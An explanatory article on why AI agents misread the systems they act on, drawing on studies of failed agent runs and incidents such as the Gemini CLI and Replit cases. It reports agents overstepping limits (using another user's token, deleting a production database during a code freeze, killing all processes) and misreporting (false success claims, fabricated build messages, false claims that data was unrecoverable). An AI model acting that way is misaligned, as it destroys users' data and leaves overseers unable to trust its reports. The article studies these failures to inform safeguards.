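# How AI agents misread the systems they act on: outdated information, confused environments, credential errors and over-reliance on their judgement

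## What an agent knows about the system it works on

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command on a computer, and reads the result before choosing the next. Programmers give agents jobs like repairing failing tests, tidying a server or moving a database, and often let them use the programmers' own access rights. Agents sometimes destroy real data during these jobs because they misunderstand the system, even though nobody has attacked them or asked for the damage. For example, an agent might mistake a live database for a test copy, or a failed command for a successful one, and then take steps that would all make sense if it were right.

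How an agent comes to have a system wrong depends first on what reaches the model, which is less than one might expect.

### The loop

In programming work, a language model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples of harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle step by step. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop can run through hundreds of tool calls,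 and it stops when the model produces a message to the user without requesting another call.

An example in Anthropic's developer documentation shows how limited an agent's contact with the system is. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model requests the test command, and the output lists three failures. It then requests the text of two files, an edit and another test run. All three tests pass, and the model reports that the bug is gone. All it saw of the program was the text of two files and the output of two test runs. If the command had tested another copy of the code, the output could have looked the same.

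An agent receives little information about its environment by default. In Bolin's example, Codex's message describing the local environment includes only the current folder and the type of shell. A separate message specifies which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network. Neither message covers which database the project's settings point to or who else is using it. The agent has to get such facts from a tool call, a stored file or a person.

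Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a longer list of the same kind of sources: the conversation, file contents, command outputs, a file of project instructions written by the developers, and notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. All of these can be wrong. Command output describes the system when the command ran, and a saved note may be a stale record, meaning stored information that was true when written but no longer is. People also misinform agents, usually by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. This makes sense because an instruction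 still applies when the description of the network is false.

Text can stay in an agent's prompt after it stops being true. Codex starts each new prompt with an exact copy of the old one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. If the current folder changes, the harness adds a message at the end and leaves the earlier one in place. When the text nears the limit of what the model can take in at once (its context window), the harness replaces older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. Claude Code adds a note when a file that the model has read changes on disk, but the agent learns of most other changes only if it looks again or somebody tells it.

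### From state to outcome

System state is what is true of the files, databases, services and permissions an agent works on. An agent's belief is what its words and actions imply about that system. The term is shorthand and doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life, but it still needs some care. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computers during security tests, and explained that Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. A model's written reasoning and its actions are both evidence of its belief, and they sometimes conflict.

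An accident develops through five stages: state, observation, belief, action and outcome. The agent observes the system's state through text, such as a command's output or a stored note, that describes it only partially. From this text and what its training has led it to expect, the agent forms a belief about the state, then chooses an action that would be sensible if the belief were true. The action runs on the system as it is, so the outcome depends on the actual state, even if the agent's belief about it is wrong.

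In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent that the disk is nearly full and asks it to delete the old test files. The server has an entry named `test-data`, which was once a folder of test files. A colleague has since replaced it with a symbolic link, an entry that points to another folder, and that folder holds the files customers upload to the live website. This is the state of the system. The agent runs `ls`, which prints only names, so its observation is the name `test-data`. Its belief, which it writes down, is that the folder contains leftover test data. Its action is to run `rm -rf test-data/*`, a command that deletes the files inside a folder without asking for confirmation. The outcome is that the computer follows the link and deletes the customers' files.

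The agent then sees no sign of a mistake. The delete command prints nothing when it succeeds, and the disk has plenty of free space, just as it would if the files had been rubbish, so the agent reports that the job is done. The long form of the listing, `ls -l`, would have printed an arrow from `test-data` to the live folder. Without the `/*` at the end, the delete command would have removed the link and left the customers' files alone.

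The observation in that example left out the information that mattered, but agents also go wrong when the observation is clear. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated workplace that had to send messages about passwords to several colleagues. After writing to one of them, Mike, it tried to switch to a chat with another, Mark. The switch failed, and the text of the page still showed the chat with Mike. The agent acted as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

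Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's context into its instructions, the history of its run and its current observations, and they call an action a hallucination when it is unfaithful to any of these. The misdirected password fits this definition, but the deleted folder arguably doesn't, since nothing in the agent's context contradicted the idea that `test-data` held test data. A test that compares actions with the agent's context will therefore miss some accidents in which the agent is faithful to that context but wrong about the system.

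Tools can be designed so that an agent has less to keep track of. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a programming agent, built in 2024, that made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's main folder. A relative path such as `config/settings` refers to different files depending on the current folder, so the model had to keep track of its location to get the path right. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, which give the full location, and the mistakes stopped. The model didn't need a better memory, because the file a path referred to no longer depended on the current folder.

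### What a wrong belief can cost

Most of an agent's wrong beliefs about a system do little harm. An agent that looks for a file in the wrong folder, for example, gets an error and tries elsewhere. Wrong beliefs about what an action can affect are much more harmful.

Production is the live system that users depend on, and staging is a copy where developers test changes before releasing them. Developers try to keep staging close to production, with the same programs and table names, so that test results will apply to production. This also makes the two easy to confuse from text alone. Often a single setting, the database address, determines which one a program connects to, and a command to empty the orders table looks the same in both.

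A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is making a request. Its scope is the set of resources and operations it allows. The service checks the credential, not the purpose of the request. If a developer creates a token for one small task and the service gives it a wide scope, whoever holds the token can do everything within that scope. A token usually looks like a string of random characters, so neither a person nor a model can tell what it permits by looking at it. An agent's access is also wide by default. Claude Code, for example, gives the agent access to any command that its user could run from the same command line.

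A destructive action removes or overwrites something and cannot easily be undone. How hard it is to undo depends on the state of the system. A deleted table can be restored from a recent backup stored somewhere safe, but without one the data may be lost. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before the model edits it so that the user can go back, but these snapshots do not cover databases, online services or deployments, and a restore skips symbolic links.

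Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that an action can damage if it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The commands for the overwrite and the deletion can look equally routine. Most of the difference between their scores comes from what the command affects, and the agent has to work that out from its observations.

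### Honest mistakes and overeager ones

An agent can do damage without misreading anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The article describes a feature in which a second model, instead of a human, reviews the agent's commands and blocks risky ones. Users had been accepting 93% of approval requests.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve of, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its actions will affect. It may assume that a shared resource is only for testing, or that somebody else's branch of the code is its own. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. A misaligned model, in the usual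 sense, pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. Its September assessment of the break-ins during security tests also found no goals beyond the assigned task, but it classified the behaviour as misaligned. The models had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured carrying on. This makes it harder to call an agent's false belief an honest mistake, because the agent may run the same command whether the evidence was missing or it kept explaining the evidence away.

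Misreading a system therefore counts as an honest mistake, but real cases often also involve some overeagerness. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The job was running on a cluster, a pool of machines shared by many people. The agent queried the cluster, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it.

The agent's mistake involved both belief and permission. It acted as though the job with the most similar name was the one the user meant, although its evidence could not establish this and the job might have belonged to somebody else. The user had authorised the cancellation of one particular job, and the agent guessed which one without asking. Anthropic's account leaves open whether the guess was right. Even a correct guess would have been unauthorised, though whether it was correct matters a great deal to the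 job's owner.

Mistake and overreach can also occur separately. In the invented `test-data` example, the user had asked the agent to delete the test files, and the agent was wrong only about what the folder was. Anthropic described a case of overreach without a mistake in the document it published with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. The model had to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but had not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it.

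Many reports give too little detail to classify a case either way. In another incident from the same document, the model thought a process it had started was broken and shut down every process the user had running on that system. Perhaps it misjudged how much the command would stop, or perhaps it knew and went ahead. Anthropic lists the case among reckless measures, but its short description fits both readings.

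Blocking a command works whatever the agent's reason for issuing it, as Anthropic points out, but better information helps only when the agent has misunderstood or doesn't know something. A listing that showed who owned each job might well have stopped the agent on the cluster from deleting someone else's work, and asking the user would have settled which job to cancel. Information about ownership would not have helped the agent with the borrowed token, because it already knew whose token it was.

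## Where a wrong belief enters, and what happens to the evidence against it

Better information helps only if an agent uses it, and agents in failed runs often already had evidence of their error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs at Villanova University, recording where each error entered, how it spread, what contradicted it and how the agents responded. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven.

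### The agent that renamed itself

Wang and colleagues explain their method with a run from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company for testing agents, where another agent sent Mark's password to Mike. In this run, an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login for the company chat. It opened the user management page in its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed its own account's name and username to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name.

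The agent guessed at web addresses for the repository and the company wiki and ran two web searches, without success. It then opened a private chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote him a message that began "Hi Alex". After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. When the run ended at 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and the account was still under the wrong name.

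The agent acted as though it had asked Alex Turner, but the top of the chat window showed Mike Chen's name. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have removed this belief but not repaired the account, because the new name was stored in the chat system.

### How the study recorded errors

Wang and colleagues describe each failure with what they call an episode record:

E = ⟨O, I, L, D, C, M, σ, U⟩

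O is the origin of the error, I the requirements it affected, L the links by which it spread, D the detections, C the responses, M the visible result, σ the scale of the evaluation, and U the uncertainty. In the example, O is the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. One link in L runs from the message sent to Mike to the belief that Alex had received it. D and C are empty, and M is the 81 turns of waiting.

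A written protocol sets out 38 fields for annotating this record. It requires the annotator to find the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, and to cite a place in the trajectory, the full log of the run, for each entry about a step. The annotator was Anthropic's model Claude, and a fresh instance read each trajectory from beginning to end.

The 95 runs, which do not include the Alex Turner run, come from two collections. Of these, 88 are from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. Magentic-One, where one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code, produced 29 of the 88. CaptainAgent, where a manager agent assembles a team of specialists, produced the other 59. The remaining seven runs are from a second collection that covers several systems.

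### Where the errors entered

In the Who&When runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected the information the agent was relying on, such as its plan, its list of facts or its belief about what a web page showed.

Agents misread or dropped an observation in only 10 runs. In 25 runs they made something up, by asserting a fact they hadn't looked up, reporting a check they hadn't made, or giving a tool a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` instead of a real key. In 40 runs, the largest group, the failure began with a bad decision even though the agent had adequate information. In some CaptainAgent runs the error was there from the start, because the manager had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task.

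*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that Wang and colleagues cite, also found that errors enter early and that misreading is a minor cause. It examined 1,794 command-line agent runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 tasks with three harnesses. Claude drafted the labels, but two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

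These annotators marked three moments in each failed run. The decisive error, which determined the eventual failure, came at a median of step 7. The run locked in at about step 12, after which the agent made no successful correction. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. Many runs were lost before anything looked wrong. In one, a command failed without any output, and the agent assumed it had succeeded and built a whole website in the wrong folder.

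False premises were the most common cause of the decisive errors, at 30.7%. In these cases, the agent acted on an assumption about the task or the system that it had not checked. Misread output caused 4.4%. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The error `sudo: not found` meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder somewhere else. The new location was inside the home folder of `root`, the administrator account, so the agent probably had full rights all along.

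Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of the decisive errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information. This includes information the agent could have looked up but never saw. The agent without `sudo`, for example, could have run `whoami` to print the name of the current user. In only 4.1% of the decisive errors did an agent carry on despite evidence against its assumption. Wrong beliefs start much more often because the agent fails to look than because it ignores evidence. Ignored evidence matters more afterwards, when the agent could still correct itself.

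### What agents did with the evidence

Wang and colleagues counted a run as containing contrary evidence if an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Of the 68 runs that did, 32 already contained the evidence when the error entered. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

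Noticing a problem didn't lead to a repair either. In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged that something had gone wrong. Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form.

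These numbers are limited evidence about agents in general because the sample included only failed runs. If an agent had fully corrected its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. Selecting only failed runs therefore nearly guaranteed that the sample would contain no complete repairs. Some runs also ended early through no fault of the agents. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request from the directing agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

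Zhao and colleagues included successful runs, so these can be compared with failed ones. Errors were common even in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where there were such signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed ones.

This supports the idea that using the evidence matters, though the gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers counted responses only up to the lock-in point, where recovery became impossible. Successful runs never reach that point, so their agents had the whole run to respond. In a typical failed run, the first visible sign came after the lock-in point, when a response no longer counted.

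Noticing an error also helps more in some kinds of work than in others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs and used models to judge whether the agent later noticed it. After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake about one time in seven.

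Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still completed the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, because failing tests exposed the errors and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Agents doing other work in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues think these agents lacked the feedback they needed to go from suspecting a mistake to confirming a fix, but they treat the recovery figures as showing the direction of the difference rather than its exact size, because the figures come from smaller samples. Their study also isn't fully independent of Zhao and colleagues' study, since both used CodeTracer, a public collection of terminal runs.

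A simple model in Wang and colleagues' appendix shows how much correction can matter over a long run. In the model, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 at each step, and a run containing an error fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 at each step. If agents never correct errors, about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. If they correct an existing error with probability 0.25 at each step, about 60% do. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration, but the 0.03 error rate is realistic. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one.

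### A model as annotator

Rahman and colleagues' results also raise doubts about using a model to annotate the Villanova runs. They asked six models to find the first mistake in trajectories that people had already labelled. The best model picked the exact step in 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. On scientific tasks, which averaged only ten steps, the best score was 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2% on software tasks, 24.6% on terminal tasks and 39.5% on scientific tasks.

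Wang and colleagues don't specify which version of Claude they used, and they leave a human check of a sample of its records to future work. They did compare its answers with Who&When's human labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's answer was within one step of the label in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. It chose an earlier step in 37 of the 88 runs and a later one in 11, which the researchers checked by hand. An earlier answer isn't necessarily wrong, because Claude was looking for where the error first appeared, while the human label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

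The finding that errors enter early is fairly reliable, since Zhao and colleagues found the same using human-checked labels. The counts of unused evidence have no comparable support. They are based on one model's interpretation of 95 runs, which nobody has checked yet, though other researchers can do so because each count refers to a place in a published trajectory.

Both collections were also published in 2025, before the current models, and most of the runs were harmless. Wang and colleagues report that no run changed a shared or outside system, but Rahman and colleagues found destructive actions in their data. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The audit by Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions,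 and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them.

### Tests with the evidence in view

A trajectory shows what happened once, whereas MIRAGE-Bench tests many models on the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent until it reached a risky decision, then saved its full context so that they could give the same text to any model and ask for the next action. They kept only decisions for which the text contained enough information to choose correctly. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each action was faithful to the context, hallucinated or somewhere in between. Its scores matched human ones in about 76% of a sample of 160 cases.

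In these 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated in 29% of cases, GPT-4o in 34% and Llama 3.1 70B in 44%. In cases like the misdirected password, where the agent's last action hadn't had the expected effect and the screen showed this, the rates were about 21%, 39% and 56% respectively. Models often acted as if whatever they needed was there, for example by trying to click a missing button or inventing a reply that nobody had sent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for conversation encourages this, because a chatbot is expected to fill gaps with something plausible.

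MIRAGE-Bench tests agents at moments selected because agents tend to go wrong there, so its rates don't show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models, which may do much better.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, for example in a file called `solution.sh` in its working folder. On Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Zhao and colleagues also used, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email and calendars, the help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%.

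An agent might leave such a file alone because using it looks like cheating, or because it suspects a trap. The experiment also tests whether agents take up unexpected help, which is different from giving up a belief that the evidence contradicts. Still, other results suggest that agents left the solution unused partly through inattention. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used a solution it had seen rose from 18% to 46%. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution, perhaps because they started editing before examining the folder.

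Agents may also hold on to a belief formed when they acted. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases from ALFWorld, a simulated household, in which an agent's reasoning disregarded what it had just observed. The researchers questioned the agent about the relevant fact at different stages. It had no strong view until it acted, but then held a firm, false belief that the next observation didn't change. The researchers call this belief inertia. Because they picked cases in which the agent had already neglected the evidence, the result describes how neglect can happen, not how often it does.

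### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and acted on the part of the system it affected. It could name several per run but had to choose the most direct one. The table lists the main controls from Wang and colleagues' results.

| Control | Runs reached | Most direct control |
|---|---:|---:|
| A separate model that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 70 | 11 |
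| A task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule that ends or escalates a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Saving and restoring the agent's state | 1 | 0 |

These are judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The figure for a separate model looks especially optimistic, since a model can be given the evidence and still miss the error, as the agent did. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asking whether the run could no longer be saved. It caught 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its warnings were right 82%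 of the time, but they rarely came before the lock-in point.

Wang and colleagues suggest some simpler controls for the Alex Turner run: a rule against changing the user directory during a task that only needs to read it, a check that a message is going to the intended person, and a limit on identical waiting turns. Any of these could have worked without another model having to understand the whole run.

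Claude judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault. In the remaining four, the error had spread to state shared with other agents, which restoring one agent doesn't change. The figure of 56 may be an overestimate, because a model can produce a different plan on a second attempt.

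Saving and restoring gets credit for only one run in the table, probably because a control had to detect the error as well as reach it. Saving and restoring can't detect an error, so someone or something else has to notice it and choose a copy saved before it entered.

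## Failed commands read as successes

An agent can correct an error most easily right after the command that caused it, before later steps depend on the result. But it has to know that the command failed, and the output often doesn't make this clear.

### How a failure goes unnoticed

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to the software that started it. Zero means success, and any other number usually means failure. Many programs, including `mkdir`, which creates a folder, print nothing when they succeed. If the harness passes on only the printed text, the agent can't distinguish a silent success from a failure whose error message was lost. One user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage, had seen tools that didn't report failed commands to the model and output cut so short that it was useless.

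Exit codes can mislead too. Suppose an agent runs `pytest | tail -5` to test a project and keep only the last five lines of output. By default, the shell (the program that carries out typed commands) returns the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even if every test fails. Similarly, if an agent tells a database to mark order 1042 as refunded and no order has that number, the database changes zero rows and reports no error, because the request was valid.

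Agents also write several steps before seeing the result of any. The line `cp -r photos /backup; rm -r photos` copies a folder to a backup disk and then deletes the original. If the disk is full, the copy fails and the shell deletes the photos anyway, because a semicolon tells it to run the next command whether or not the previous one succeeded. With `&&` instead, the shell deletes the photos only if the copy returns zero. An agent can make the same mistake over many calls if it works through a plan and treats each finished step as successful. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder made this mistake.

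Occasionally an agent produces the success message itself. Another user in the frontpage thread described an agent that couldn't get a build to work. The agent ran `echo`, a command that prints whatever text it is given, to print a message saying the build had succeeded. The message then appeared in the log as command output.

### The Gemini CLI case

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move its files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename its current folder. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder next to the old one, then ran commands to move the files.

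Gupta couldn't find the new folder, and when he asked the agent to undo the moves, it couldn't find the files. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the agent told him that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the later moves as successful, and that the loss was irreversible.

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis. He concluded that the folder never existed, so Windows gave each file the folder's name in turn and overwrote the previous file. Gupta warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written this part with the help of AI.

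Windows can destroy files this way, but only under certain conditions. The `move` command puts a file into the target if the target is an existing folder. If nothing by that name exists, `move` treats the target as the file's new name. Suppose an agent moves three files, one command at a time, to a folder called `archive`:

| Command | If the folder `archive` exists | If nothing called `archive` exists |
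|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\archive` | The folder holds `a.txt` | `a.txt` becomes a file called `archive` |
| `move b.txt ..\archive` | The folder holds two files | `b.txt` replaces that file, and the contents of `a.txt` are gone |
| `move c.txt ..\archive` | The folder holds three files | `c.txt` replaces that file, and the contents of `b.txt` are gone |

Each command reports that it moved one file, whether or not the folder exists. In the right-hand column, only the contents of `c.txt` survive, under the wrong name.

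This can happen only if Windows doesn't ask for confirmation. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs inside a batch script or the user has turned the prompt off. Each file must also be moved by a separate command. Gemini had used a single command, `move *`, for all the files, and users in the frontpage thread pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to one file name. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, in PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, the first file takes the missing folder's name. The command then displays an error because a file with that name already exists. A backslash at the end of the target makes clear that it is a folder. When one user tried to move a file to a missing folder written this way, Windows reported that it couldn't find the path and moved nothing.

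Other readers noticed that overwriting would have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but the listing showed no such file. One of them guessed that `mkdir` had worked after all, and that `..` (the folder above the current one) had led somewhere unexpected. Another user later quoted a message from Gupta's bug report on GitHub, in which Gupta said he had searched further and found the files at the top level of his C: drive, and apologised for the alarm.

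This correction is second-hand, but it explains why the desktop held no leftover file. It has spread less widely than the original story. WinBuzzer's article and AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* still describe the files as permanently deleted.

If Gupta's later message is right, the agent was wrong twice. It first believed the files were in a new folder next to the old one, then that they no longer existed. It had told Gupta that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder. It could therefore send files to a place it couldn't inspect, and it described files it couldn't find as lost.

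*Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in their environments, attributes 23% of GPT-4.1's failures on file tasks to losing track of where it was, such as mistaking the current folder and running file operations in the wrong place. The share was 29% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and 10% for o3, a reasoning model.

### The Replit case

A few days before Gupta's experiment, an agent had made a similar false statement about lost data, but after a real deletion. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from a user's description. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

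The agent deleted the production database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin had already complained that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and that it gave him false results for a unit test, which checks one small part of a program.

It is unclear from the reports what the agent believed when it ran the deletion, so the deletion may be overreach more than misreading. But the agent was plainly wrong about the system in what it told Lemkin afterwards. According to ITPro, the agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes as something a rollback reverses.

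According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or hadn't known about the recovery options. A user who believes a false report that every copy is gone may stop looking, or start rebuilding on top of data he could have restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

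### How often agents report success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common false success is on two benchmarks. The paper defines false success as an agent claiming it completed a task when the state of the environment doesn't match that claim. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database has no record of one.

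The first benchmark, tau2-bench, has agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After each run, a program compares the final state with the one the task required. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs.

Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases like "has been processed" or "all set" marked a false success, and phrases like "I'm unable to" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human marked an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures and 361 messages with both kinds of phrase or neither. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false.

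The method may overcount false claims of success. If an agent changes a booking as it says but also charges the wrong card, the method counts a false claim because the run failed and the message contains a success phrase, even though the claim about the booking is true. A human check of 200 runs matched the labels in 91.5% of cases, so the overall findings are probably sound.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30–35% for the two Claude models, 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A model that rarely fails can have a high share and still mislead few customers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

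The setting made an even larger difference. False successes accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks. The reason may be that the simulated customer there can also act on the system and check it, and so can object if the phone still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one of the three settings works this way and it produced just 15 false successes.

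The second benchmark is AppWorld, the simulated email and calendar environment that Engländer and colleagues also used. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on particular phrases. Advani used only two agent designs, because the other two recorded "success" every time they recorded anything. The chosen agents recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims, about 71%, were false.

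Much of the gap between 7% and 71% probably comes from differences between the models. The AppWorld runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far older than the tau2-bench models. In a typical AppWorld false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and declared the task complete. The tau2-bench models are also about a year old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable measurement of their successors.

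### Detecting a false success from the log

Companies often use a second model to judge from an agent's log whether the agent completed its task. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts on tau2-bench and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

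The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message and 0.58 with the message included. Judges tended to take confident wording as evidence that the work was done. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise its best score.

A much simpler program did better. It learns from labelled examples which words and word pairs in a run accompany false success. Versions of it scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training data. One took about a millisecond to check a run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

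Advani also reports that if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the simple program would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. These figures aren't comparable because the program and the judges were tested on sets with different proportions of false successes. Judging by its figures, about 7% of the runs in the program's set were false successes, whereas nearly half of the successes the judges assessed were false. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the judges' set would catch only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on this proportion, so the program's advantage is real but smaller than the 72% and 13% figures suggest.

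The program also depends on familiar vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, it scored 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest version scored 0.79 to 0.83. A similar program scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but it was separating false successes from failures that the agents had admitted, which an operator can already do by checking what the agent recorded.

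Half of the runs in the flagged 10% were false alarms, so Advani recommends using the program to choose which runs a person should review. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims directly against the environment.

### Reading back the result

A read-back check does this one step at a time. After each write, the agent or its harness reads the affected part of the system and compares it with what the command should have produced. For example, it lists a folder after creating it, fetches an order after updating it to check its status, and confirms how many tests ran as well as how many failed. Gupta identified the lack of such a check after `mkdir` as the main fault in his case.

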